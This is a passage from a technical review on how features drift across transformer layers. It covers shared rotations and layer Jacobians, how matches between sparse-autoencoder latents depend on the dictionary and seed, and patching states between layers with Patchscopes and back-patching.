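| Four layers apart | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

The map helped in all four models. A cosine of 0.58 leaves 66% of a vector's squared length unexplained, and a cosine of 0.79 leaves 38%, so a common rotation removes very roughly half of the mismatch over four layers.

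The values measured without a map fit independent random turns much better than a steady rotation. At a cosine of 0.89 per layer, a steady rotation would bring the cosine to about -0.32 after four layers, as in the chain problem, while independent random turns would leave it at 0.63. The features seem to turn together, but in a new direction at each layer.

The first of Gangloff's two cautions is that single vectors are noisy. In the middle layers, vectors from two halves of a concept's texts agree only to about 0.70. By the usual correction for sample size, vectors from two independent, full-size sets of texts would agree to 2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.70), or about 0.82.

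Yet the correlation between neighbouring layers' tables is higher than that, at 0.88 to 0.90. This is possible because the same texts supply the vectors at every layer, which is the second caution. If the texts about rings happen to share a tone with the texts about graphs, that chance similarity appears in both layers' tables and raises their correlation. It can also improve the fit of the map.

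The pseudo-concepts consist almost entirely of such accidents and drift at the same rate as real concepts, so the meaningful part of a single concept vector probably drifts at about that rate too. Relational similarity has no comparable check, but one could be made by computing one layer's vectors from half of the texts and the other layer's from the other half.

The texts' vocabulary may also explain a stable table of relations. Word statistics for the same texts capture how close two concepts are in a graph of mathematical definitions at least as well as the concept vectors do. A layer that encoded only vocabulary could therefore produce much the same table as its neighbours.

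It is also unclear whether later layers use these vectors. Adding one to the model's state changed the model's writing only slightly. The vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the directions that, according to the Jacobian lens, most raise the score of the concept's name. The directions that later layers use may drift more or less than the ones Gangloff measured.

### A rotation fitted to other data

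Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 Small, fitted a rotation to the states of ordinary tokens, and checked whether it also carried the concepts from layer to layer. The rotation had an R² of 0.93, measured against the assumption that nothing moves. Because no concepts were used to fit the rotation, accidents in the concept texts cannot shape it. This makes it better evidence for common drift than a map fitted to the concepts themselves. The models are small, however, and their states vary along only about ten effective dimensions in the middle layers. Larger models may leave more room for features to drift separately.

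Oskin traces the turn to part of each layer's linear response. If a small vector x is present in the stream, the layer adds roughly Mx to it, for some matrix M. Any such matrix is a sum of two parts:

M = S + A, with S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and A = (M − Mᵀ)/2

The symmetric part S stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular axes. The antisymmetric part A adds a vector perpendicular to x, which turns x. In the rotation example, M has rows (-0.4, -0.8) and (0.8, -0.4). Its symmetric part removes 0.4 of any vector, and its antisymmetric part adds a perpendicular vector 0.8 times as long. When applied to a, the two parts give (-0.4, 0) and (0, 0.8), which sum to the update from the original example.

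Oskin found that the common turn corresponds to the matrix A. This gives a simple reason why features would drift together, because A acts on all of them to the extent that a layer responds linearly.

A feature's exact direction seems to matter little to how well a network works. Two models trained from different random seeds represented the same concepts in directions about 90 degrees apart, even after Oskin aligned their output directions. He also built a fixed rotation into the middle of the network before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. If a network works equally well in whichever coordinates it is given, a change of coordinates between two layers is no reason to call a feature new.

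In the last few layers, however, the best common rotation accounts for only 0.38 of the change by the same kind of measure, and 64% of the resulting state is new content that no rotation of the earlier state supplies. The state also becomes 1.74 times as long, which a rotation cannot cause. The method can detect a rotation, since it gave a value of 1.00 when Oskin inserted one by hand. The model therefore adds its prediction as a new vector and carries the earlier content along, rather than rotating its intermediate concepts into the predicted token.

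### What layer Jacobians show

A more direct way to study drift is to measure how each layer changes every small vector, whether or not the vector represents a concept. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the full Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples.

About 98% of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians come in complex pairs. Each pair describes a plane in which the layer rotates vectors and stretches or shrinks them. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that rotation occurs at every depth. The percentage is less striking than it sounds, because a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random numbers would have about 99% of its eigenvalues in complex pairs.

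Their measure of self-alignment is more informative. It compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions the layer maps them to. A value of 1 means the two sets span the same space, as they do when the layer only stretches its input, and a value of about 0.016 means they are unrelated. In Llama, self-alignment rose from 0.04 near the start to 0.70 near the end. Early layers therefore redirect what they amplify, while late layers mostly preserve its direction.

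Self-alignment is higher in the late layers because they change the stream less. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of the Jacobian that copies the stream forward, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. Training also contributes to the difference between layers. In OLMo before training, the Jacobians of the middle and late layers were almost perfectly symmetric, and training made the Jacobians of the early and middle layers turn vectors more.

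This may be compatible with Oskin's finding that the largest departure from rotation comes at the end, though the two seem to conflict. A Jacobian describes only the response to small changes, and a layer can barely change old features while adding a large new vector.

The Jacobians also show that no layer in Llama preserves all angles, as a pure rotation of coordinates would. A rotation stretches all directions equally, so the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch is 1. In Llama, this ratio is 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers and can reach a million in the first and last layers. An orthogonal map can still work well for a few hundred concepts, because they cover a small part of the space and the ratio depends only on the two most extreme directions.

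Unequal stretching compounds with depth. For Llama, the product of all the layers' Jacobians has an effective rank of 6.7, so small changes to the input end up mostly along about seven of the 4,096 directions. For OLMo, the effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 after. Two unrelated features that pass through such a product can come out pointing nearly the same way. A match after translation through the whole network is therefore weaker evidence than one after translation through four layers.

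These products may understate how well concepts keep their relations to one another, because a Jacobian computed at one token position leaves out the information that later layers copy in from other tokens.

### Why the measured cosines differ

Other studies report much faster drift than Gangloff's does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) extracted steering directions for risk-taking from four chat models. The cosine similarity between versions of the same direction was about 0.5 when they came from layers two apart, and close to that of two random directions when they came from layers eight apart.

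One of their nine methods was an exception. It averaged the model's states over whole answers that the model wrote while playing a bold or a cautious character, and the directions it found at two layers still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 when the layers were 14 to 16 apart. This doesn't rule out a common rotation, since a rotation in many dimensions can turn some planes quickly and others barely. Most of the other methods read a single position, so averaging over many tokens may also have picked out something more general and more stable than they did.

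Data from Kocielnik and colleagues only partly support their description of the coordinates as rotating while the relations between directions stay fixed. Directions that change the model's behaviour stay nearly perpendicular to those that change its reports about itself at every depth tested. But the cosines among directions built from task instructions, and among those that change self-reports, rise over the first half of the network and then level off. A rotation cannot cause this rise because it preserves the angles between vectors. A shared linear map that stretches some directions could, so the result is evidence against a pure rotation but not against shared drift.

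Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, followed 17 concepts, including sarcasm and negation, through 29 models. For each concept, he measured how well each layer separates sentences that express it from sentences that don't, then divided the network into regions around the layers where separation peaked. A concept's directions at the first and last layers of a region had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.285.

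| Study | Source of the directions | Layers compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangloff | Last token of 35–90 texts per concept | Neighbours | 0.88–0.90 |
| Henry | Last token of about 250 sentence pairs | Neighbours, at the end of a region | 0.83 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Mostly one token, from opposed instructions, descriptions or choices | Two apart | about 0.5 |
| Henry | Last token of about 250 sentence pairs | Start and end of a region | 0.285 |

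Much of the difference between Gangloff and Henry may come from distance alone. Henry's concepts averaged 2.21 regions per model, so a region in a 28-layer model would cover about 13 layers. Twelve random turns with a cosine of 0.89 each would reduce the overall cosine to 0.25, close to Henry's figure. His results also depend on where he draws the boundaries, because longer regions have lower cosines.

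The estimates from Kocielnik and colleagues imply a cosine of about 0.71 per layer, so the distance between layers does not explain their faster drift. Most of their directions come from the last token of a prompt, including the position just before the model gives an answer. The state there may change unusually quickly as the model computes which answer to give. Their models also have only 28 to 34 layers, while one of Gangloff's has 64, so each layer is a larger share of the network.

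Noise explains less of the drift than one might expect. Henry reports the lowest cosine across layers of all the studies, yet directions computed from two halves of his data had a cosine of about 0.97, compared with Gangloff's 0.70. However, Henry measured this agreement only at the peak of a region, where the concept is easiest to detect. The concept may barely have formed at the start of a region, so part of the apparent turn could be a direction emerging from noise. Henry could also understate drift, because he ignores the sign of the cosine and would count a complete reversal as no drift.

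These cosines alone cannot show whether features drift together, because Henry and Kocielnik and colleagues compare each direction only with its own earlier version. A value of 0.3 is equally possible whether all features turn together or each turns differently. The same ambiguity arises when training changes a model. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, handles it by measuring the general change in states alongside the change in one direction, but compares matching layers before and after training, not layers at different depths.

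### How much drift is left for single features

The held-out tests give a rough upper limit on individual drift. By Gangloff's figures, the common map leaves 4 to 12% of a concept vector's squared length unexplained between neighbouring layers, and 17 to 38% over four layers. Some of this may not be individual drift, because the map was fitted to at most about 150 concepts, and a new concept can have components in directions for which the map had no data.

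However, the limit applies to averages over many texts. The crosscoder latents drifted at very different rates, which suggests that finer features may behave differently. The same map could still move all these latents if they lie in planes that rotate at different speeds. One could test this by fitting a rotation to ordinary token states, as Oskin did, and checking whether it maps each latent's decoder direction at one layer to its direction at the next. Any latents for which this fails would be drifting independently.

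For layers a few steps apart in the middle of a network, it is reasonable to assume that most drift is shared and to correct for it before comparing directions. With a threshold of 0.7, a typical concept compared across four layers would pass in all four models after applying Gangloff's map, but would fail in at least one without it. The assumption is much weaker for features that a model adds in its last layers, since these have no earlier direction to rotate. At any depth, it also doesn't establish whether a later feature descends from an earlier one, because a rotation fits the recorded states of the rewired network just as well.

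## How far matches depend on the dictionary

Correcting for shared drift makes two directions easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose which directions to compare. Most counts of persisting features use directions learned by SAEs, which depend on each SAE's size, training data and random starting weights. If 60% of the latents at one layer have a match at the next, that figure depends on the two SAEs' dictionaries as well as on the network.

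### Matching one dictionary to another

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 30 at layer 5 need not have anything to do with latent 30 at layer 6. Matching usually takes three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one SAE and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Pair the latents. One rule gives each latent its nearest neighbour, so several latents can share a partner. The other finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity.
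3. Keep only the pairs above a threshold, often 0.7.

The two pairing rules can disagree. Suppose that latents p and q at layer 5 point at 30 and 85 degrees in a plane, and latents r and s at layer 6 point at 55 and 0 degrees. Both p and q are nearest to r, with cosines of 0.91 and 0.87, but a one-to-one assignment can't give r to both. Pairing p with r would leave q with s, for a total cosine of 0.99, so the assignment pairs p with s and q with r, for a total of 1.73. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the two rules select nearly identical sets of matches in real dictionaries.

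The threshold matters more, because a one-to-one assignment gives every latent a partner, even a poor one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) matched latents between two SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to words about medicine and disease, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. This pair would probably count as a match under the 0.3 threshold used for the GPT-2 Small figures given earlier.

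### Counts that disagree

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents one to one by minimising the total squared distance between their weights. For vectors of length 1, this is the same as maximising total cosine similarity, because the squared distance between u and v is 2 − 2cos(u, v). But they first multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's firing threshold, so the matching depends on length as well as angle. These thresholds grow with depth, as the residual stream does.

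Balagansky and colleagues applied the method to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the layers of Gemma 2, and had a language model compare the written descriptions of matched latents. It judged almost no pairs to have the same meaning before layer 10. Such pairs were more common in later layers, where the descriptions stayed similar for about five layers. The researchers also skipped a layer by encoding the state before it, replacing each latent with its match in the next layer's SAE, and decoding the result. From layer 10 onward, this hurt the model's performance only slightly.

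The poor matches in the early layers may come partly from the SAEs. The average number of latents active on a token falls from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even sparsity for the same network, the matched latents reconstructed the next layer's state significantly better.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, cite the earlier study as showing that most features in the stream stay relatively unchanged, although that study gives no overall percentage. To look for each latent's origin, they find the nearest latent in three other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's state, the attention output and the MLP output. A close match only in the previous state suggests that the layer passed the feature on. A close match only in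 the attention or MLP output suggests a new feature. Close matches in both the previous state and either output suggest that the layer processed an existing feature.

Laptev and colleagues tested these labels by checking which of the matched latents were active on the same token. In the first six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the origins of active latents were often unclear. After layer 18, most active latents continued one from the previous layer. The researchers then deleted the matched latent's vector and checked whether the later latent stopped firing. Deleting the closest match stopped it far more often than deleting one chosen at random from the five closest. Because layers only add to the residual stream, this success means the layer did not restore the feature by other means. The test provides good causal evidence, but only over one layer at a time.

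Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided matching altogether. They trained one SAE on the states from all layers, treating each layer's state as a separate example. As in Yun and colleagues' dictionary, each latent has one fixed direction, but here its strength can also be followed on a single token. If z_j(l, t) is the strength of latent j at layer l on token t, its distribution over layers is

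P(l | t, j) = z_j(l, t) / Σ_k z_j(k, t)

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer. Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, but the variance was about a hundred times greater when they pooled many tokens than on a single token. For example, a latent might fire only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. Its variance is then zero on every token but is 9 over the whole sample. Anyone who looked only at the pooled data would conclude that the latent persists through the network.

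The model seems to use the same direction at different depths in different contexts, perhaps because it computes the feature earlier in some texts than in others. Drift on a fixed schedule would not explain this, because each direction would then be in use at the same layer on every token. The SAE also contributes to the pattern, because it keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer and can drop a feature that has weakened but is still present. First translating the states with the tuned lens made little difference. In larger models, latents were active at more layers on a single token.

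The lowest count comes from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), which studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that takes the gene activity of single cells as input. The table compares Kendiukhov's results with those of *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, which used a much lower threshold.

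| Model | Latents per layer | Cosine threshold | Share of latents with a match at the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | 0.3 | 13% at the first step, 84% at the second, 60–70% later |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.3 | 17% at the first step, 48% at the second, over 95% in later layers |
| Geneformer | 4,608 | 0.7 | 2–3% |

Kendiukhov also compared when latents fire and found almost the opposite result. Between 97% and 99.8% of the latents he tested had at least one partner five or six layers later that fired together with them more than eight times as often as chance would predict. This threshold is low because a typical latent in his SAEs fires on about 0.7% of positions, so two such latents can pass by coinciding on only 6% of their firings. But the best partners averaged about 100 times the chance rate, so many latents probably have a later counterpart with a closely matching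 firing pattern that the direction test misses.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies counted latents. Laptev and colleagues sampled tokens and recorded every latent active on them, so latents that fire often count many times. Kendiukhov counted each latent once. If frequent latents persist more, the two methods will give different percentages for the same network.

### What two runs on the same layer share

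These percentages mean little unless we know how many latents would match between two SAEs trained on the same layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

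Suppose a second SAE at layer 5 matches 30% of the first one's latents, and an SAE at layer 6 matches 27%. The match rate is then only a tenth lower at layer 6, which suggests that about 90% of the features persisted. If the second SAE at layer 5 had matched 90%, the same 27% at layer 6 would suggest that only 30% persisted.

Dividing one rate by the other is only a rough correction. Suppose each SAE recovers a feature's direction with an independent error, so that the learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one. Two SAEs at the same layer would then learn directions with a similarity of about 0.72, just above the 0.7 threshold. If the true direction also rotates between layers, with a similarity of 0.89 before and after, as Gangloff's concept vectors typically did, the similarity between the learned directions falls to about 0.64 and the match fails. A modest rotation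 in every feature could therefore eliminate most matches.

The same-layer baseline also depends on how the SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. SAEs trained with the older penalty on activation strength agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used small SAEs of the older kind, reported that over 90% of latents recur. A same-layer rate from another study is therefore of little use.

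Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind Gemma Scope that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, and they think Balagansky and colleagues' matches probably depend on this. When several solutions are equally good, two SAEs that start from the same weights and train on similar data are more likely to reach the same one. The caveat also applies to Laptev and colleagues' main experiments and to the 95% for Gemma in the table. The matches may still be real. Matching latents by their position in the list worked badly for Balagansky and colleagues, so the shared start had not kept each latent in the same position from layer to layer. A proper test would train several SAEs at each layer from different seeds, then compare the match rate between layers with the rate between SAEs at the same layer.

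### Equal function without equal features

Two SAEs can also reconstruct a layer's states about equally well with different latents. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did nearly as well as the reference, measured by how well the model predicted text when using the reconstructed states. The table shows how many latents passed Paulo and Belrose's test for two kinds of SAE.

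| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

In the small dictionaries, at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder directions of a BatchTopK latent pointed to the same partner in 67% of cases, although the directions were rarely close enough to count as a match. The match rate was low mostly because partners resembled each other imperfectly.

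These figures suggest that the match rate of 2 to 3% in Geneformer could come largely from the SAEs. Kendiukhov trained each SAE with five passes over a million positions and reports no same-layer match rate. Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs, trained on 5 million tokens, shared only 2% of their latents with the reference at the same layer. The comparison is loose, because their test was stricter and their dictionaries larger, but Kendiukhov's conclusion that the model rebuilds its biological features at every layer still needs a same-layer baseline. His data do contain one sign of real change, a steady decline in matches with distance. Of the latents at the first layer, 114 had a match one layer later, 67 after four layers, 10 after eight and one after ten. As in the chain problem, training errors alone would not produce this decline.

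### Which features persist most strongly

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* measured how many standard deviations the cosine similarity of a matched pair of latents lies above that of random pairs. In GPT-2 Small, the written descriptions of the two latents had an average similarity of 0.682 for pairs more than 50 standard deviations above chance, and 0.157 for pairs less than 5 above. The difference was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where the averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

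Manual inspection showed that the strong pairs were overwhelmingly single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants. Most were names such as "Cruz" and "Scott". This makes the similarity scores less impressive, because two descriptions that both mention "Cruz" will be alike, while a language model may describe a vaguer feature differently each time. The persistence is also less surprising, because a word's identity is available from the start. The directions for these features lie close to the word's own input vector, so there is little reason for them to change across layers.

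In Geneformer, the longest-lasting features were the least informative by Kendiukhov's measure. Among the first layer's latents, 59.6% of those present in at most three layers matched a known biological category, compared with 3.7% of those that lasted longer. Known categories may be a poor guide to which features are useful to the model, but a high persistence score evidently doesn't identify the features that matter most.

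To test whether these latents have any effect, the single-token study also subtracted each latent's contribution from the stream and measured the change in the model's score for the corresponding word, using other latents of similar strength as controls. Across seven combinations of model and SAE collection, these deletions lowered the score significantly more than control deletions did at 178 of 208 layers. In Gemma 2 2B, deletions in late layers lowered the score 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in early layers. Early deletions disturbed the logit-lens readouts of later layers more in total, partly because more layers follow them.

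These causal results also depended on the dictionary. With Gemma Scope and a separate collection of BatchTopK SAEs, deletions at 92 to 100% of layers significantly changed the readout of at least one later layer, compared with 31 to 34% for Llama Scope, a collection for Llama models. That gap could reflect differences between the models as well as the SAEs, but the study also compared two collections on the same Gemma models. Across 627 pairs of latents matched by word, deleting the BatchTopK latent disturbed later readouts nearly twice as much as deleting the Gemma Scope latent. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the word's score by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other.

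The two collections gave nearly the same number of affected later layers in 93% of pairs for words from code and mathematics, but in 29% for function words. So even a causal test of persistence, applied to the simplest kind of feature, can measure how an SAE divides a word's representation among its latents.

### Is there a correct set of features?

Some researchers doubt that SAEs find a single correct set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that latents change with the size of the dictionary and that a further SAE can break them down into more specific ones. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the space of activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses. If no single correct set exists, the question of how many features persist across layers has no single answer.

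Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for animals at both layer 5 and layer 20. A larger dictionary might split it into mammals and birds at layer 5 but into pets and wild animals at layer 20. We would then find one persistent feature with the small dictionary, but two features that vanish and two that appear with the large one. More training data would not necessarily remove this discrepancy. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features under four conditions, but the deflationary view denies one of them, which is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features.

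Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 from different random seeds. A latent reappeared in another run with an average probability of about 0.75, but few latents were close to that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing stable latents harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly compensated for unstable latents firing less often.

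Someone who claims that features persist across layers can therefore limit the claim to latents that recur in nearly every run at both layers. This removes much of the dependence on the random seed, but not on the kind of SAE, since all 96 SAEs had the same design and may share its biases. The limit may also exclude real structure, because the unstable latents differed individually from run to run but together occupied much the same part of the space.

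Two SAEs can represent the same space with directions that don't match. One might use the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another the perpendicular directions (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7.

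Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features confined to a small subspace. The SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. The deflationary argument is incomplete because a network can have a definite set of features that SAEs fail to identify. Disagreement between SAEs is good evidence against reading features directly off one dictionary, but weaker evidence that no correct set of features exists.

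Comparing whole subspaces across layers can avoid some of the ambiguity. The single-token study compared the 50 main dimensions of each layer's decoder directions, with identical subspaces scoring 1. In GPT-2 Small, the score was 0.26 between the first two layers, close to the 0.22 or so expected for random subspaces of that size, and above 0.9 for most later pairs. Much of the turnover among individual latents in those later pairs may therefore come from the SAEs dividing up a stable space differently. In Gemma 2 2B, the average score was only 0.51 from the sixth layer on, although over 95% of latents had a match in later layers. A lenient threshold and a shared random seed may have inflated that match rate. The subspace score may also miss features that persist, because 50 dimensions are a small part of Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream.

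## Whether a state from one layer works at another

Researchers can also compare two layers without a dictionary. They take a state from one layer, put it in the place of another layer's state, and check whether the rest of the network handles it like one of its own. This kind of patching takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and record the state h at layer l and a chosen token.
2. Apply a map f to h, or leave it unchanged.
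3. Run the model on a target prompt, which may be the same text, up to layer l*.
4. Replace the state of one token there with f(h), and let the remaining layers run.

The Jacobian lens swaps changed one concept within a layer's state, whereas this test moves a whole state between layers. If f leaves the state unchanged, the layers after l* must read it using the directions they normally use, so the patch tests the direction criterion. If f is a map between the two layers, the patch tests the translation criterion.

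In the rotation example, suppose a researcher replaces the state after layer 6 with the layer-5 state (3, 0). Layer 7 then reads a as 1.8 and b as -2.4 instead of 3 and 0, unless the researcher rotates the state first.

The rotated patch works just as well in the rewired network, where the states are the same but *a* at layer 6 does not come from *a* at layer 5. A successful patch therefore shows that later layers can use the feature in this form, but not that the model itself carries it from one layer to the other.

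### Controls

States from different layers differ in length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the stream's length grows to about √L. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the stream's length steady by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of parts added so far.

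Most models do not do this, so a state from layer 25 would have a length of about 5, and one from layer 4 a length of about 2. Normalisation removes this difference from the next layer's input, but that layer's output is added to the unnormalised state. An update of length 1 at right angles to the state turns it by about 27 degrees if the state has length 2, but by only about 11 degrees if it has length 5. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes an imbalance in how much influence layers have to the growing norm. A late state placed in an early layer is therefore hard for the next layers to change unless the researcher first shrinks it, here to 2/5 of its length.

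Mixing in random vectors shows how precise a patched state's direction has to be. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) replaces each state in patches that worked with another of the same length, at a chosen cosine to the original. To get a cosine of 0.6, one would add 0.6 times the original to 0.8 times a random perpendicular vector of equal length. If the patch still works, its success can't be used to tell the original direction from one 53 degrees away, the same angle *a* turns in the rotation example.

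Patching in a state from another prompt at the same layer gives a baseline. If the state fails at its own layer, its failure at another layer isn't evidence of a difference between the layers. Comparing results across layers can also expose errors. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) inserted nearly final states at every layer of one model because of a mismatch in layer numbering. The correct token's score recovered by the same amount at every layer, and by more than the expected maximum. A nearly final state probably already contains the answer in the form that the unembedding reads, and later layers may leave the answer intact if they only add to the state.

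Finally, patching from a source with the wrong content tests whether the patch carries anything specific. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) moved activations between emotional texts from two sets. At the best layers, patches between texts with the same emotion succeeded in 75 to 87.5% of cases, with only eight pairs per test. Patches between different emotions, such as rage and grief, succeeded in all 17 pairs. The paper concludes that these patches carry a general signal that a text is emotional, not which emotion it expresses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this kind of problem, where correlated variables move together, among the main risks of patching.

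### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned patching between layers and prompts into a general method for reading states. The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases in which the target layer is always the last one. Patchscopes also lets a researcher choose an earlier target layer and a prompt that draws out a particular kind of information.

One such prompt lists random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, so the model tends to repeat whatever token the patched state represents. In four models, from layer 10 upward, this method predicted the model's next token better than the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens did. Many middle-layer states therefore contain a prediction that the model's later layers can extract but a direct projection to the vocabulary misses.

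Another experiment patched the state for a country or company into a question about it, such as "The largest city in x". For questions about a country's currency, the patch gave the right answer 51% of the time, compared with 18% for a trained probe. It did significantly better than the probe on six of 12 kinds of question and worse on one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information, so the state for "United States" need not contain "New York City". The result shows that the later layers can use the state to identify the country in its new position, as a test of sameness requires, but it is weaker evidence about what else the state holds.

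They also used patching to correct reasoning errors. Vicuna 13B could answer both parts of 46 two-step questions separately, but it answered only 9 (20%) of the combined questions correctly. The researchers then moved the state from the end of one step to the end of the other, for example from the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" to the end of "The current CEO of". With this patch, the model answered 23 (50%) correctly. Prompting it to think step by step gave an accuracy of 36%. The comparison favours the patch, because a question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layers worked, and the researchers already knew where each step was in the text.

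### Late states in early layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied why models fail on two-step questions. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. Using Patchscopes, the researchers could usually read the intermediate answer in the early layers, at the last token of the first step, and the final answer in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. They suspected that models fail when the intermediate answer appears too late, after the layers that store the second fact.

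To test this, they recorded a state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the state into an earlier layer at the same token. This is called back-patching. They used it on questions the model had answered incorrectly despite knowing both facts.

| Model | Layers | Failed questions | Repaired by patching the end of the first step | Repaired by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
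| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

In these figures, a question also counts as repaired if any pair of layers works. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs with the target below the source. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 54% of questions would count as repaired. Real patches are not independent, and the model with the highest rate has relatively few pairs, so luck is unlikely to explain everything. But without a random-vector control, we cannot tell how much it explains. All the questions that the model had answered correctly stayed correct, but that required only one harmless patch per question.

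Patching the last token's state into an earlier layer may also succeed simply by strengthening an answer the model already has, without any early layer using John Lennon to find Yoko Ono. In 33 to 65% of the failed cases, Patchscopes could already find the right answer in that token's state. Patches at the end of the first step are better evidence that early layers can use a late representation of the intermediate result.

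A back-patched state passes through some layers twice, so later studies tried to separate the benefit of a better state from that of the extra computation. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) examined questions that depend on context, such as whether a "bank" seen by someone holding a fishing rod is a financial institution. They argue that models fail when the question's tokens draw on the representation of "bank" before the model has resolved its meaning. Back-patching raised accuracy, and a "frozen" version that removed the extra computation did about as well.

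Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, applied back-patching to models that take both images and text. In these models, the states of image tokens come to resemble those of matching text only in later layers, after information has passed from them to other tokens. Moving the later states back to earlier layers raised accuracy on visual tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing 32% of the gap with the text versions of the same tasks. The gain is much smaller than the one Biran and colleagues found, but luck is less likely to have inflated it, because Nikankin, Arad and colleagues chose the best layers for each model and task rather than for each question. In about 79% of settings, the same procedure gave smaller gains on text prompts, whose states need no such alignment.

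Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the patch up to ten times. In all but one combination of model and task, accuracy fell after the first patch. They think each pass moves the states further from those the layers processed in training. Apparently, early layers can use a late state, but the states they produce from it differ somewhat from the late layers' usual input.

The explanation for two-step questions is also less certain now. *Auto-Patching* (2025) found that patching worked best with states from around layers 10 to 12. It attributes the weaker results from later layers to their states being specialised for predicting the next token. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first intermediate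 result, which became readable at layer 5.6. The paper proposes that the early layers recall many related facts at once, and that back-patching restores this recall. The order in which the answers became readable may partly result from the method, because the layers after a patch could complete the missing steps.

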